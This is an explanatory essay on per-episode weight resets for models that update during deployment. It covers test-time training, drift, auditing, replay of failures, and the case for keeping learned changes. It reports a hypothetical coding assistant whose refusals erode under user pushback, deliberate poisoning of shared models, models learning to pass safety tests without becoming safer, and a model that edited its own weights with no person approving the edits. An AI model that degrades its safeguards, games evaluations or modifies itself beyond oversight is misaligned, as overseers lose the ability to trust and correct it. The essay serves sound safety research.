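# Resetting a Model's Weights After Each Task So That a Deployed Model Stays Fixed

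## How a model can change its weights during use, and what a reset does

A per-episode reset lets an AI model change its weights to adapt to a task, then discards those changes when the task ends and restores the version that the developer tested and released. Developers test one particular version of a model and their results hold for that version, so the reset keeps their safety claims tied to something stable. Most language models in commercial use don't need this rule because nothing a user does alters them, but that may change. The literature search for the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating models during deployment, a fast-growing area between using a fixed model and training a new one.

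### Weights, training and release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text, which the software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write a paragraph, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. Models of the same design share the same procedure and differ only in their weights.

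Training sets them. They start out random. A training program feeds the model a passage and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss is a single number that comes out large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. Calculus then yields the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

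W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old)

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient, and η the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the step moves the weight to 0.498. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback steers the model towards answers that people preferred.

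The developer stops training, saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint), tests it and releases it. These base weights, usually written θ, stay fixed from then on. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's explainer, points out.

A model's weights don't have to be frozen during use, though. In 2010, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues let a network keep taking gradient steps on the text it had just processed, which made it better at predicting the rest of the text. Researchers call this technique dynamic evaluation. According to the online note *Dynamic Evaluation*, it went out of fashion because of an emphasis on models that are simple to deploy, on proprietary cloud services, and on throughput over quality. None of those reasons has to do with safety, and being able to test a fixed model was a side benefit.

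### Test-time training, step by step

The term "test-time training" goes back to *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019). Its method turned a single unlabelled test input into a small learning problem and updated the model on it before predicting. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure for language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. With the reset included, the procedure is as follows.

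1. Start from the base weights θ.
2. Take adaptation data D from the task itself.
3. Compute adapted weights θ' = T(θ, D). The update rule T covers the choice of loss, the learning rate, the number of gradient steps and the set of weights that may move.
4. Produce the answer with θ'.
5. Discard θ' and restore θ.

Step 2 takes the most ingenuity, because a new task rarely comes with training data. Akyürek and colleagues worked on visual puzzles, each with two to seven solved examples and an unsolved one. They hid one solved example, asked the model to work it out from the others, and trained on the known solution, then repeated this with a different example hidden. Adding rotated and recoloured copies turned a handful of examples into as many as 250 training items. On 80 puzzles, the accuracy of a model with one billion weights rose from 5% to 29%. The scores are now out of date, but the method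 is still in use. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes a rival system for the same puzzles that also trained separately for each task, starting each time from the same saved model. This took 12 or 51 seconds per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, depending on the model.

A coding assistant makes a more practical case. In the simplest version, D would be the files of the repository that the user wants changed, and T a few gradient steps of next-token prediction on those files. The assistant would then write its fix with weights that had shifted slightly towards the names and habits of that code. (A company could also train a model on its repository once and keep the result, which is the approach of *SERA* (2026). That is ordinary specialisation: the company can test the specialised model before anyone uses it.)

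In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou built a version in which D comes from the work as it proceeds. Their agent, a language model that issues commands in a loop and sees the results, tries to fix a reported bug in a software project and may make up to 150 calls. By default, the system trains after every five steps on recent text from the episode, which for the coding tasks is a short progress note that the base model writes about the work so far. The system takes two gradient steps on the note, and the next commands come from the adapted weights. When the attempt ends, the system discards the adaptation and starts the next bug from the base model. Across 150 bugs and three repeated runs, the share of bugs that the agent fixed rose from 35.6% to 38.4% for a model with 9 billion weights and from 57.8% to 62.7% for one with 27 billion.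 Wang and colleagues attribute this modest gain to the agent staying on track over long attempts, not to any new ability.

Their experiments also show that the adapted model's own actions shape the text for the next update, which the formula θ' = T(θ, D) does not make explicit. If the agent gets stuck and repeats a failed command, the system trains on the repetition, which makes further repetition more likely. Wang and colleagues measured how far the adapted model's output probabilities had moved from the base model's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On failed attempts at a text-based household game, plain updating pushed the divergence above 2.0 late in the episode. Reducing the weight of repeated phrases in the loss kept it below 0.5. So drift, the growing distance from the version that the developer tested, can build up within a single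 task.

### All the weights, an adapter, or a memory module

Step 3 does not specify which weights may change, and that choice determines how a reset works in practice. In the early work on dynamic evaluation, all of them could change. This is awkward for a provider with many users, because two people whose tasks have changed the weights differently can no longer share one copy of the model. The provider also has to keep a clean copy to restore from.

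Updating only some of the weights takes less compute. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) made only certain matrices in the last quarter of the network writable, about 453 million weights in a model of 8 billion. The system took one gradient step after each chunk of 128 tokens and restored the original values at the start of every document. After a 32,000-token stretch of a book, or about 250 steps, the writable weights had moved by only 0.1% to 0.2% of their overall size. Even so, models of the standard design predicted the text better, with a loss 5% to 8% lower. They had picked up style and vocabulary but did not recover facts from parts of the document they could no longer access.

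An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). Gradient steps change only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536 at rank 8, the setting Wang and colleagues used. In Wang and colleagues' system, one frozen base model served 16 attempts at once, each with its own private adapter, and the software could swap in an updated adapter in under a tenth of a second. To reset the model, the system only has to drop the adapter, without copying back any weights. But an adapter is not inherently temporary. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies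 how long a change lasts separately from how much of the model it touches, and lists LoRA fine-tuning as a permanent change.

The third option is to build part of the network for the purpose of changing. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the term fast weights for a small network that the system updates rapidly during use and that serves as a memory, next to ordinary weights that stay frozen. The best-known example for long texts is TTT-E2E, from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. The problem it addresses is cost. In a standard model every new token looks back at all earlier ones, a mechanism known as full attention, and this gets slower as the text gets longer. TTT-E2E looks back only at the most recent 8,000 tokens or so. To keep something of what came before, it trains on the text as it goes, one gradient step for each batch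 of b = 1,000 tokens:

W_i = W_(i−1) − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1)), summed over the tokens t in batch i

The model takes about 128 such steps over a text of 128,000 tokens. Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network change (an MLP layer processes each token separately, while an attention layer mixes information between tokens). Each block that changes also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned before release.

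TTT-E2E differs from dynamic evaluation in how its starting weights are trained. Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well as they stand. Tandon and colleagues instead trained starting weights to predict well after the updates, by running the updates during training and adjusting the starting weights to reduce the resulting loss. In a toy model without attention, updating conventionally trained weights barely helped, while updating weights trained this way gave predictions almost as good as those of full attention. At full scale, with 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of text, TTT-E2E matched full attention at prediction and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at exact recall, finding a passkey in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

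The base model is expected to change during use. Yu Sun, one of the project leaders, told VentureBeat to think of it "as an RNN with a huge hidden state". An RNN, or recurrent neural network, carries a running summary through a text, and it is still considered the same model when that summary changes. The comparison is fair as long as the updated layers are reset when the text ends. If they carried over to the next document, they would work less like a summary and more like further training. When several documents share one training sequence, the updated layers must return to their starting values between documents. These resets slowed training, so Tandon and colleagues avoided them by leaving out all documents shorter than 8,000 tokens.

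### Three places to keep what a system learns

An AI system can store what it picks up during use in three places, which *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts into levels. At CL1, information builds up in the context, the text available to the model in the current session, and is lost when the session ends. At CL2, the system writes to an external store, such as notes, files or a database, and can consult it in later sessions while the weights stay fixed. At CL3, the weights themselves change.

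External memory can improve an agent's performance a good deal without any gradient step. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights improved over repeated attempts at the same tasks, carrying over only its memory store. The game-playing agent in *Sensi* (2026) keeps structured knowledge in a database and puts it back into the context on every turn. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues replayed transcripts of earlier attempts to a frozen model, and its average success over four sets of tasks rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. They note that text in the context works at once and leaves the weights intact, but it takes up limited space and adds computation to every call. They also note that weight updates use no context space but take a lot of computation to make, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

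The same text can have a different effect depending on where it is kept. Wang and colleagues found that one model's success rate in the household game was 49.3% with its progress notes in the prompt, 54.3% when it was trained on the notes instead, and 50.7% with no notes at all. Results from one model and one game are too little evidence to rank the three places.

Test-time training with a reset doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Pacchiardi and colleagues define CL3 by changes that persist across sessions, and they give test-time training as an example. But a system that restores θ after every task keeps none of its weight changes, so its adapted weights, like context, don't carry over to the next user.

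### The reset, and the model that gives the answers

A per-episode reset discards all adapted weights at the end of an episode and restores the base weights before the next one begins. An episode may be one document, as in Saka's experiments, or one puzzle or bug. The opposite policy is persistent adaptation. Mirtaheri and colleagues, for example, carry their adapter over from task to task, in one experiment through 22 issues from a single code repository. Some schemes fall between the two, resetting at fixed intervals or restoring only some layers. The definition also covers weight changes made without gradients. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its own weights through a programming tool, with training switched off, and every session still started from the original weights. A reset restores only the weights, so notes in an external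 store remain unless someone deletes them as well.

A reset fixes only the starting point of each episode. The answers come from the updated weights θ', which usually keep changing during the episode. In the coding case, an attempt that uses all 150 calls goes through about thirty updates at the default update frequency, and each batch of commands comes from slightly different weights. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Update Counts* that the number of updates describes such a system poorly. They compared 24 update schedules for one small model with a memory that it updates while reading. The schedules had the same total number of updates and differed only in which layers changed more often, yet accuracy on a retrieval test ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%.

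These changes can also affect the model's performance outside the task. Saka wrote facts into a model's weights by training on sentences that stated them, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 36 to 38 points. Distilling a conclusion into an adapter with a different training objective left the score unchanged. These results show that a score measured on θ may not hold for θ'. They do not show that ordinary test-time training does such damage, because both methods deliberately store something specific and are more intrusive than the light updates Saka used for reading.

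Pacchiardi and colleagues object that current practice treats AI systems as frozen artefacts and assesses them at release. This is reasonable for a model with frozen weights and no memory. But if a model adapts during a task and then resets, the safety tests run on its released weights, θ, while the user gets answers from its adapted weights, θ'. Applying the test results to θ' requires a further argument.

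## The case for resetting so that tests of the base model still apply

Researchers who use test-time training reset their models as a matter of routine. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, describe restoring the base weights after each answer as standard practice. The safety argument for doing so does not seem to have a published advocate, but one can reconstruct it from what evaluators rely on when they test a model. In its strongest form it goes like this:

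1. Testers examine a fixed object, the base weights θ.
2. Their findings support a safety claim about the deployed model for as long as that model is the same object.
3. A model that keeps what it learns becomes a different object, and nobody can say beforehand how different it will be or in which respects.
4. Restoring θ after every episode makes the model the same object again before the next episode starts.

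If this is right, a claim that testers established for θ holds at the start of every episode, no matter how many came before. The argument does not cover what happens after an episode starts.

### Why evaluators need fixed weights

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a government safety institute that tests a model M and reports on its capabilities and risks before M goes to users. The report is useful to those users because they get the same M that the institute tested. If M learns from its users, they soon deal with M′, then M″, and the report describes a model that is no longer in use.

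The post's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware and explains why, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object to its refusals and say, often truthfully, that they are security professionals testing their own systems. The model learns that people who push back usually have a good reason, and over thousands of interactions it refuses less and less. Six months later, the original refusal test no longer describes its behaviour, although nobody attacked it. Conversations with security researchers could also teach it about exploitation, so the capability results would go out of date too.

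CodeBot is a thought experiment, and according to the post, the leading models do not yet use continual learning at scale. The mechanism is still plausible, because safety training and useful skills are stored in the same weights, so updates meant for one can change the other. Stephanie Chan, in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, cites earlier research in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) weakened models' safety training even when the data were harmless. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists two ways in which a safe model could drift: malicious users could feed it poisoned data, or it could lose its safety training by accident.

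With a reset, CodeBot could still adapt to a user's code during a session, and perhaps to the user's complaints. But it would start each session in month six with the same weights it had in month one, so the refusal test results would still apply at the start of every session.

A developer could instead keep the changes and test the model again. Chan doubts that this is practical at present, because evaluations are too expensive to run continually. There is also more to test. *Thomson* (2026), a project that continues training existing models, notes that evaluators of such a model have to establish both how good the final model is and what changed from the starting checkpoint.

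Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both raise a further problem with repeated testing. A model that learns from everything it processes also learns from the tests, and it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A reset prevents this in the weights by discarding whatever the model learned from a test, so testers can run the same suite a hundred times on the same θ.

The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) says that safety work currently has a "last-mover advantage", because developers finish with safety training and tests and the weights don't change afterwards. A model that keeps learning after release loses this advantage, since its interactions with users change the weights after the safety work is done. Resetting the weights after each task restores the advantage at the start of the next one, but the model can still change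 during a task.

### How damage accumulates, with numbers

Suppose each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the model's refusals, independently of the others, and only a reset repairs the damage. The number is made up, but it lets us compare the two policies.

With a reset after every episode, the damage lasts until the end of the episode in which it occurs. On average, it affects 1 episode in 1,000.

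Without resets, the model gets through n episodes undamaged with probability 0.999ⁿ. For n = 1,000 this is about 0.37, so the chance that the model is damaged by then is about 63%. The expected number of affected episodes is the sum of the chances that the model is damaged in the first episode, the second, and so on:

Σ (1 − 0.999ⁿ), for n from 1 to 1,000, ≈ 368

This figure is an average over many imagined deployments and includes the episode in which the damage occurs. In 37% of those deployments, nothing goes wrong in the first 1,000 episodes. In the rest, the damage affects about 580 episodes on average, because every user who arrives after the damage gets the damaged model.

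| Episodes | Chance that the model is damaged by the end, without resets | Affected episodes, without resets | Affected episodes, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 4,008 | 5 |

Resetting only stops one bad episode from affecting later ones. It does not lower the 1 in 1,000 chance that updating makes an episode go wrong. A provider that ran a million episodes a day would still have about 1,000 bad ones, and tests of θ alone would not have measured that risk because it comes from the updating.

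The assumption that nothing repairs the damage favors resets. In practice, a provider might notice that its model had stopped refusing and restore an earlier version. If it restored θ after every 100 episodes, whether or not it had noticed anything, about 49 episodes in 1,000 would be affected, compared with 368 with no repair and 1 with a reset after every episode.

Assuming that episodes are independent may understate the risk of persistent adaptation, because updates that each look harmless can also do harm together. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) tests a safeguard for a model that updates as it reads. The system makes an update permanent only if the update does not raise the model's loss on an independent passage. The researchers found that they had to test each update on top of all the earlier accepted ones, since changes that seemed safe separately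 could be harmful in combination. A developer who kept updates across thousands of episodes would face the same problem, but would have to run a whole suite of safety tests instead of one loss comparison.

Image recognition offers an older example of slow accumulation. In *Persistent Test-Time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2024), an image classifier adapted to the same collection of corrupted pictures 20 times in a row. The adaptation helped during the first few passes, but then the error rate slowly rose. Anyone who had stopped after the early passes would have concluded that the method worked. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, makes the general point that one successful update is not evidence of lasting safety.

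These experiments measured accuracy, text prediction and task success, so they do not show whether or how quickly refusals would weaken. The 1 in 1,000 above is not an estimate.

### Keeping users apart

In the example, one user's episode could damage the model for everyone who came later. If a company's engineers worked with a shared model that kept its updates, the model might also pick up details of their unreleased product and reveal them to a competitor. An attacker could deliberately train a shared model a little at a time. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that this would be harder to catch than an attack through today's fine-tuning services, where a provider can filter the whole dataset at once. According to Transformer, if a chatbot updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably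 make it forget its initial training.

Resetting the weights after every episode keeps one user's updates from reaching another user, provided that users don't share an episode and that episodes running at the same time each have a private adapter or copy of the weights. If a whole department shares a session for a month, that session is one episode, and the reset does not keep one member's updates from affecting the others.

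A provider could also separate users by giving each customer a private adapter and never resetting it. In the worked example, if 100 customers ran 10 episodes each on their own copies, damage would affect about 5.5 of the 1,000 episodes instead of 368, because it could not spread beyond one customer. But the provider would no longer have one model. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects that if models develop with use, there will be at least as many models as users. An audit before release could establish what the original was capable of, but it could not cover a copy that had since learned from a year of use in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

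A shared model that keeps learning has a single current version, but it mixes what it learns from different users. Giving each user a permanent private adapter avoids this but leaves the provider with thousands of versions. Resetting the weights after each episode keeps users separate and starts every episode from the same version, but it discards whatever the model learned.

### A version that auditors can identify

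Auditors need a way to name the model they audited. At present, a dated label can refer unambiguously to one set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether a model becomes a new version after learning from a million interactions, or ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports letting released models go on learning, but argues that the main drawback is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. After its release, a model collects benchmark results, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the operator changes the weights, this evidence has to be gathered again.

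Liu and colleagues' solution uses the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of sixteen levels, so a weight can change slightly and still round to the same level. They store new knowledge in these small changes, so that rounding the changed weights gives back the released file. They then compare every weight with the original. In an experiment on a model with 8 billion weights, all 6.9 billion weights under this constraint matched after each of six rounds of learning. In another experiment, the comparison found one weight out of 1.4 billion that had moved too far.

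A provider that resets its model can run an equally strict check with less effort by comparing a hash of the restored weights with a hash of the tested weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, changes if any bit changes, so matching hashes show that the weights are the same. If the provider trains adapters, the check is simpler still, because the base weights never changed and the provider only has to confirm that no old adapter remains attached.

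But the provider has to check the weights that are producing answers, because an intact file on disk is not evidence about an update that is still active in memory. Liu and colleagues' learning model could always be rounded back to the released file, yet in one run its score on a commonsense test had dropped by 8.2 points after the first round of learning. They are careful not to claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model.

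Weights can also change without anyone meaning to change them. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), a study of a tool that checks for security problems, an automatic migration of model files replaced the weights behind two arms of a running experiment. The researchers concluded that the system should record the model's provenance with every response, and that they should exclude any run whose provenance had changed or gone missing. A provider that resets should do the same at the start of every episode, because a reset to the wrong file would repeat the same error each time.

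Resetting is of limited help to an outside auditor who can see only the model's answers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined how models from five providers judged venture pitches. It found a preference for elite education in all sixteen runs over thirteen months, but one model's pattern of effects changed within a year while its name stayed the same. No contract promised the auditors a stable model or a notice period, and when providers disclosed a change, they did it on a website and not in the model's response. A reset ties each episode to θ, but it doesn't stop a provider from quietly replacing θ, so an auditor benefits only if the provider also publishes which θ it restores.

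### Replaying a failure

When a model does something harmful, investigators want to reproduce it and find the cause. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if the model keeps learning, investigators may not be able to tell whether the fault came from the original training, from what the model learned from users, or from an interaction between the two.

Resets narrow the search for a failure's cause, because the adapted weights at the moment of failure depend on θ, the update rule and the data from that one episode. Investigators who have logged these can load θ and run the episode again. The coding agent that Wang and colleagues built makes about thirty updates in its longest attempts, so investigators would have to repeat at most about thirty. If the system had kept its updates over 1,000 such attempts, they would have to repeat up to 30,000 in the right order, including updates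 from other customers' private work. Saving a checkpoint after every episode would spare them the recomputation by giving them the weights from just before the failing episode, but they still wouldn't know how the weights came to be that way.

The replay may not be exact, because the same calculation can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, and a website that the agent consulted may have changed since. Logs of random choices and of everything the agent received from outside help with this. Investigators also need a copy of any notes the system carried over from earlier sessions. *Context Scaling* (2026), which deals with systems that store such material, recommends that incident records trace a harmful decision to the document, tool output, stored memory or model update that preceded it.

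### Arguments that come close

*From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026), a speculative preprint, proposes a related approach in which the trained weights never change, on the grounds that weight changes are hard to audit, trace to a cause and reverse. A reset fully solves the problem of reversal and makes causes easier to trace. It does little for auditing, because weight changes are as hard to interpret during an episode as they would be if they lasted.

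*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* comes closer to defending resets. It warns about agents that can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint developers tested, and expresses the hope that companies will not release such agents to the public. Resets limit how long an agent can drift, but not how far it can drift in that time. Similarly, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that regulators require deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested. Resetting brings that distance to zero at the start of each episode, though the post does not mention resets among its remedies.

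Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that it is already hard to guarantee that a fixed function is safe for every possible input, and harder still for a function that rewrites itself, because there is no clear point at which to stop checking. Resetting the weights provides such a point. But the base weights θ are still hard to verify, and if the original tests missed a way of getting round the model's refusals, the reset will restore that weakness before every episode.

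Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems trained by reinforcement learning should go on learning after release, but they first set out the case for keeping them fixed. On that view, developers can test a fixed policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish the limits of its performance before anyone uses it. No one can test a language model exhaustively, because it can receive more different inputs than anyone could ever try. Behdin and colleagues instead object that the world changes after release, so a fixed policy either becomes unsafe as it degrades or needs people to update it, which carries its own risks.

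## The case for keeping some of what the model learns

A reset discards useful learning along with the harmful kind. Suppose a coding agent spends an afternoon working out how a company's software fits together. The next morning it starts again from its release weights, and the company pays for the same work twice. Some writers would avoid this by leaving the weights frozen and having the system write down its lessons as readable text. Others hold that some kinds of learning have to go into the weights because notes can't capture them.

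### Frozen weights and readable notes

People who favour keeping what a model learns as written notes have most of the same worries as people who favour resetting its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is part of a 2026 sequence of posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, that generally favours text as the place for lasting memories. The post describes a learning system by how bounded and how legible its updates are. Updates are bounded to the extent that there is a limit on how far the system can drift, and legible to the extent that a person can read what it has learned.

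Suppose a coding agent finds that a project's tests fail unless someone resets the database first. If it records this in a notes file and reads the file at the start of its next session, an engineer can open the file and correct or delete the note. If the system instead took a few gradient steps on the afternoon's work, the lesson would be stored somewhere in millions of weights, mixed with whatever else those steps changed, and the engineer could not simply delete it.

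Control over what a system keeps matters because its lessons after release are not chosen in advance. Before release, developers can remove training environments that reward bad behaviour. After release, a system learns from whatever work people give it, and some of that work rewards the wrong things. The post compares this to the way staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and those who earn by engagement may drift towards content that grabs attention. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a learning agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. If the system stores its lessons as text, a filter can check what it retained as well as what it was shown, and the operator can remove memories if its behaviour has strayed too far from the tested version.

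Text memory has its own risks, since files are easy to copy and can spread bad habits. It also takes up space in the model's context. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a context of 1 million tokens holds at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million tokens would hold about six hours, and 10 billion about eight months. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might cover several months of experience.

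Notes take less space than recordings because they keep only conclusions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a hypothetical example of a model that has a context of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. The model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, so the other half is full after 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them to make room for more. The weights change only with each new release, which also brings the larger gains in ability.

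### Byrnes's argument that understanding has to be in the weights

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that notes can replace changes to the weights, however long the context. He explains why in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and in the discussion below it. One of his examples is a network that learns an Atari game by trial and error, with its weights changing over a million iterations. A second network is trained to imitate the first as it improves, and then its weights are frozen. Byrnes thinks the second network would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves, past anything it saw its teacher do, because it would have to reproduce in its temporary internal state what the first achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps.

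In his main thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with everything related to linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or take the subject further.

A language model produces each new token in one pass through its layers, first to last. Some ideas have to be understood in order, since nobody can understand eigenvectors without knowing what multiplying by a matrix does, and the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. A model reading an unfamiliar textbook can write a partial result into its context and read it on the next pass, but its weights haven't changed, so the note is as unintelligible to it as the textbook was. Byrnes writes that "owning a library full of unread math textbooks does not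 make someone a mathematician". He compares the model with a student who has the same books and a notepad. She is also baffled at first, but over some weeks her brain changes and the sentences begin to make sense. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would help very little.

He concludes that future language models might match what a sealed community of brilliant people could do in about a minute, before human learning has had time to matter, but not what they could do in a hundred years, when they could invent whole new sciences. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar but more cautious claim that learning within the context probably recombines representations the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones.

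The best reply in the discussion is that writing tokens gets around the limit on layers, because the last layers' results can return to the first layers as text. If the model writes a good explanation of what a matrix is, the early layers can turn it into a rich internal representation, which the software stores and later passes can look up. For later tokens, that store serves much the same purpose as updated weights. The commenter who makes this argument concedes that current models are bad at it, but thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's own notes are only more of the same. The two disagree about whether any text could teach eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. He points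 to indirect signs, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend each year on training data and the trouble that models have with unusual private codebases, but such observations go out of date quickly.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to ideas that are absent from the training data. He thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new, and that the same is true of a model. On this view, the coding agent in the opening example may need only good notes. He also doesn't claim that updating the weights of today's language models would be enough. He doubts that a closed system of them could invent useful concepts and train those concepts into itself.

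Simpler knowledge is also hard to put into weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports experiments that wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models and tracked each fact through 20 to 100 later writes. Training on a bare statement taught the models to recite it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4. The paper calls it "undecided" whether facts can accumulate this way.

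### A model that edits its own weights and starts afresh each time

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the self-editing model that The Rio Times reported on. The model's design lies between the two positions. The weights change, as Byrnes thinks they must, but the model changes them through short programs that a person can read, and every session begins from the base weights. It is an open Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights. In each session it receives its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python workspace where it can read and replace its weights but not train them. The model may run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

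The weakness it found was that the model often failed to stop. In the diagnosis at the start of one session, about 80% of the model's answers hit the token limit before they were finished, but 96% of the completed answers were correct. On one test problem, the base model repeated a single sentence 549 times. Most of the edits were therefore meant to make the model finish its answers, and they taught it no new mathematics.

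In the main version of the experiment, the surrounding software tests each edit once before submission, on 256 practice problems that the model can't see during the session. The model gets the result and then submits or withdraws the edit. Of the eight sessions, three ended with no edit worth keeping, two ended with the model withdrawing an edit after the check showed almost no gain, and three ended with a submitted edit. Fan and colleagues then ran the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The base model got 57.2% right, and the edits from sessions 1, 2 and 8 got 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The gain from session 1 was too small to distinguish from chance. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of a certain type, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

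Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over these sessions. The scores did rise in the order the sessions ran, but the gains do not build on one another, because every session starts from the same weights and each submitted edit replaces the previous one. The sessions differed only in random seed. The check also compares each edit with the base model, not the edit currently in use, so if session 8 had run first, the edit from session 1 would have replaced it and accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 57.8%.

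The check was also a poor guide to how good an edit was. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively on the new problems. Session 2 gained 6.6 points on the check and 4.0 on the new problems. An operator who kept the edit with the best check result would have chosen session 2's over session 8's, which did better on the new problems.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion-weight model broke itself in its own tests and withdrew. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal a loss. These runs had no outside check before submission, and their results are a good reason to add one.

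The software ran the check and the model made the decision, so no person approved any of the edits. In their conclusion, Fan and colleagues recommend that every new version a model makes of itself be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and be "confirmed by a person before it is used". But they measured accuracy and whether answers finished, and did not test refusals or other safety behaviour. The results cover one family of models and mostly mathematics, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

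### What limits on lasting changes would involve

An operator that kept weight changes for longer than a session would need some way to restrict them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed the most direct one, a maximum distance from the tested version, θ. The operator measures this distance and stops the learning, or rolls the model back, when it passes the limit. It could compare the weights themselves or the outputs, for example by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over a fixed list of prompts.

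Nobody has established what limit would keep a safety claim valid, and distance in the weights is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Before an experiment in which the 27-billion-weight model had to repair a damaged copy of itself, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random noise at three strengths. On 24 easy problems, the undamaged model scored 69.8%. The damaged copy scored 70.8% with the weakest noise, 66.7% with noise three times as strong, and zero with noise ten times as strong. Anyone who set a limit from the first two results would have had no warning of the third. Random noise in one place is only a rough approximation of gradual learning, but there is no reason to expect the effects of learning to be more predictable. Output distance measures behaviour more directly, but only on the listed prompts.

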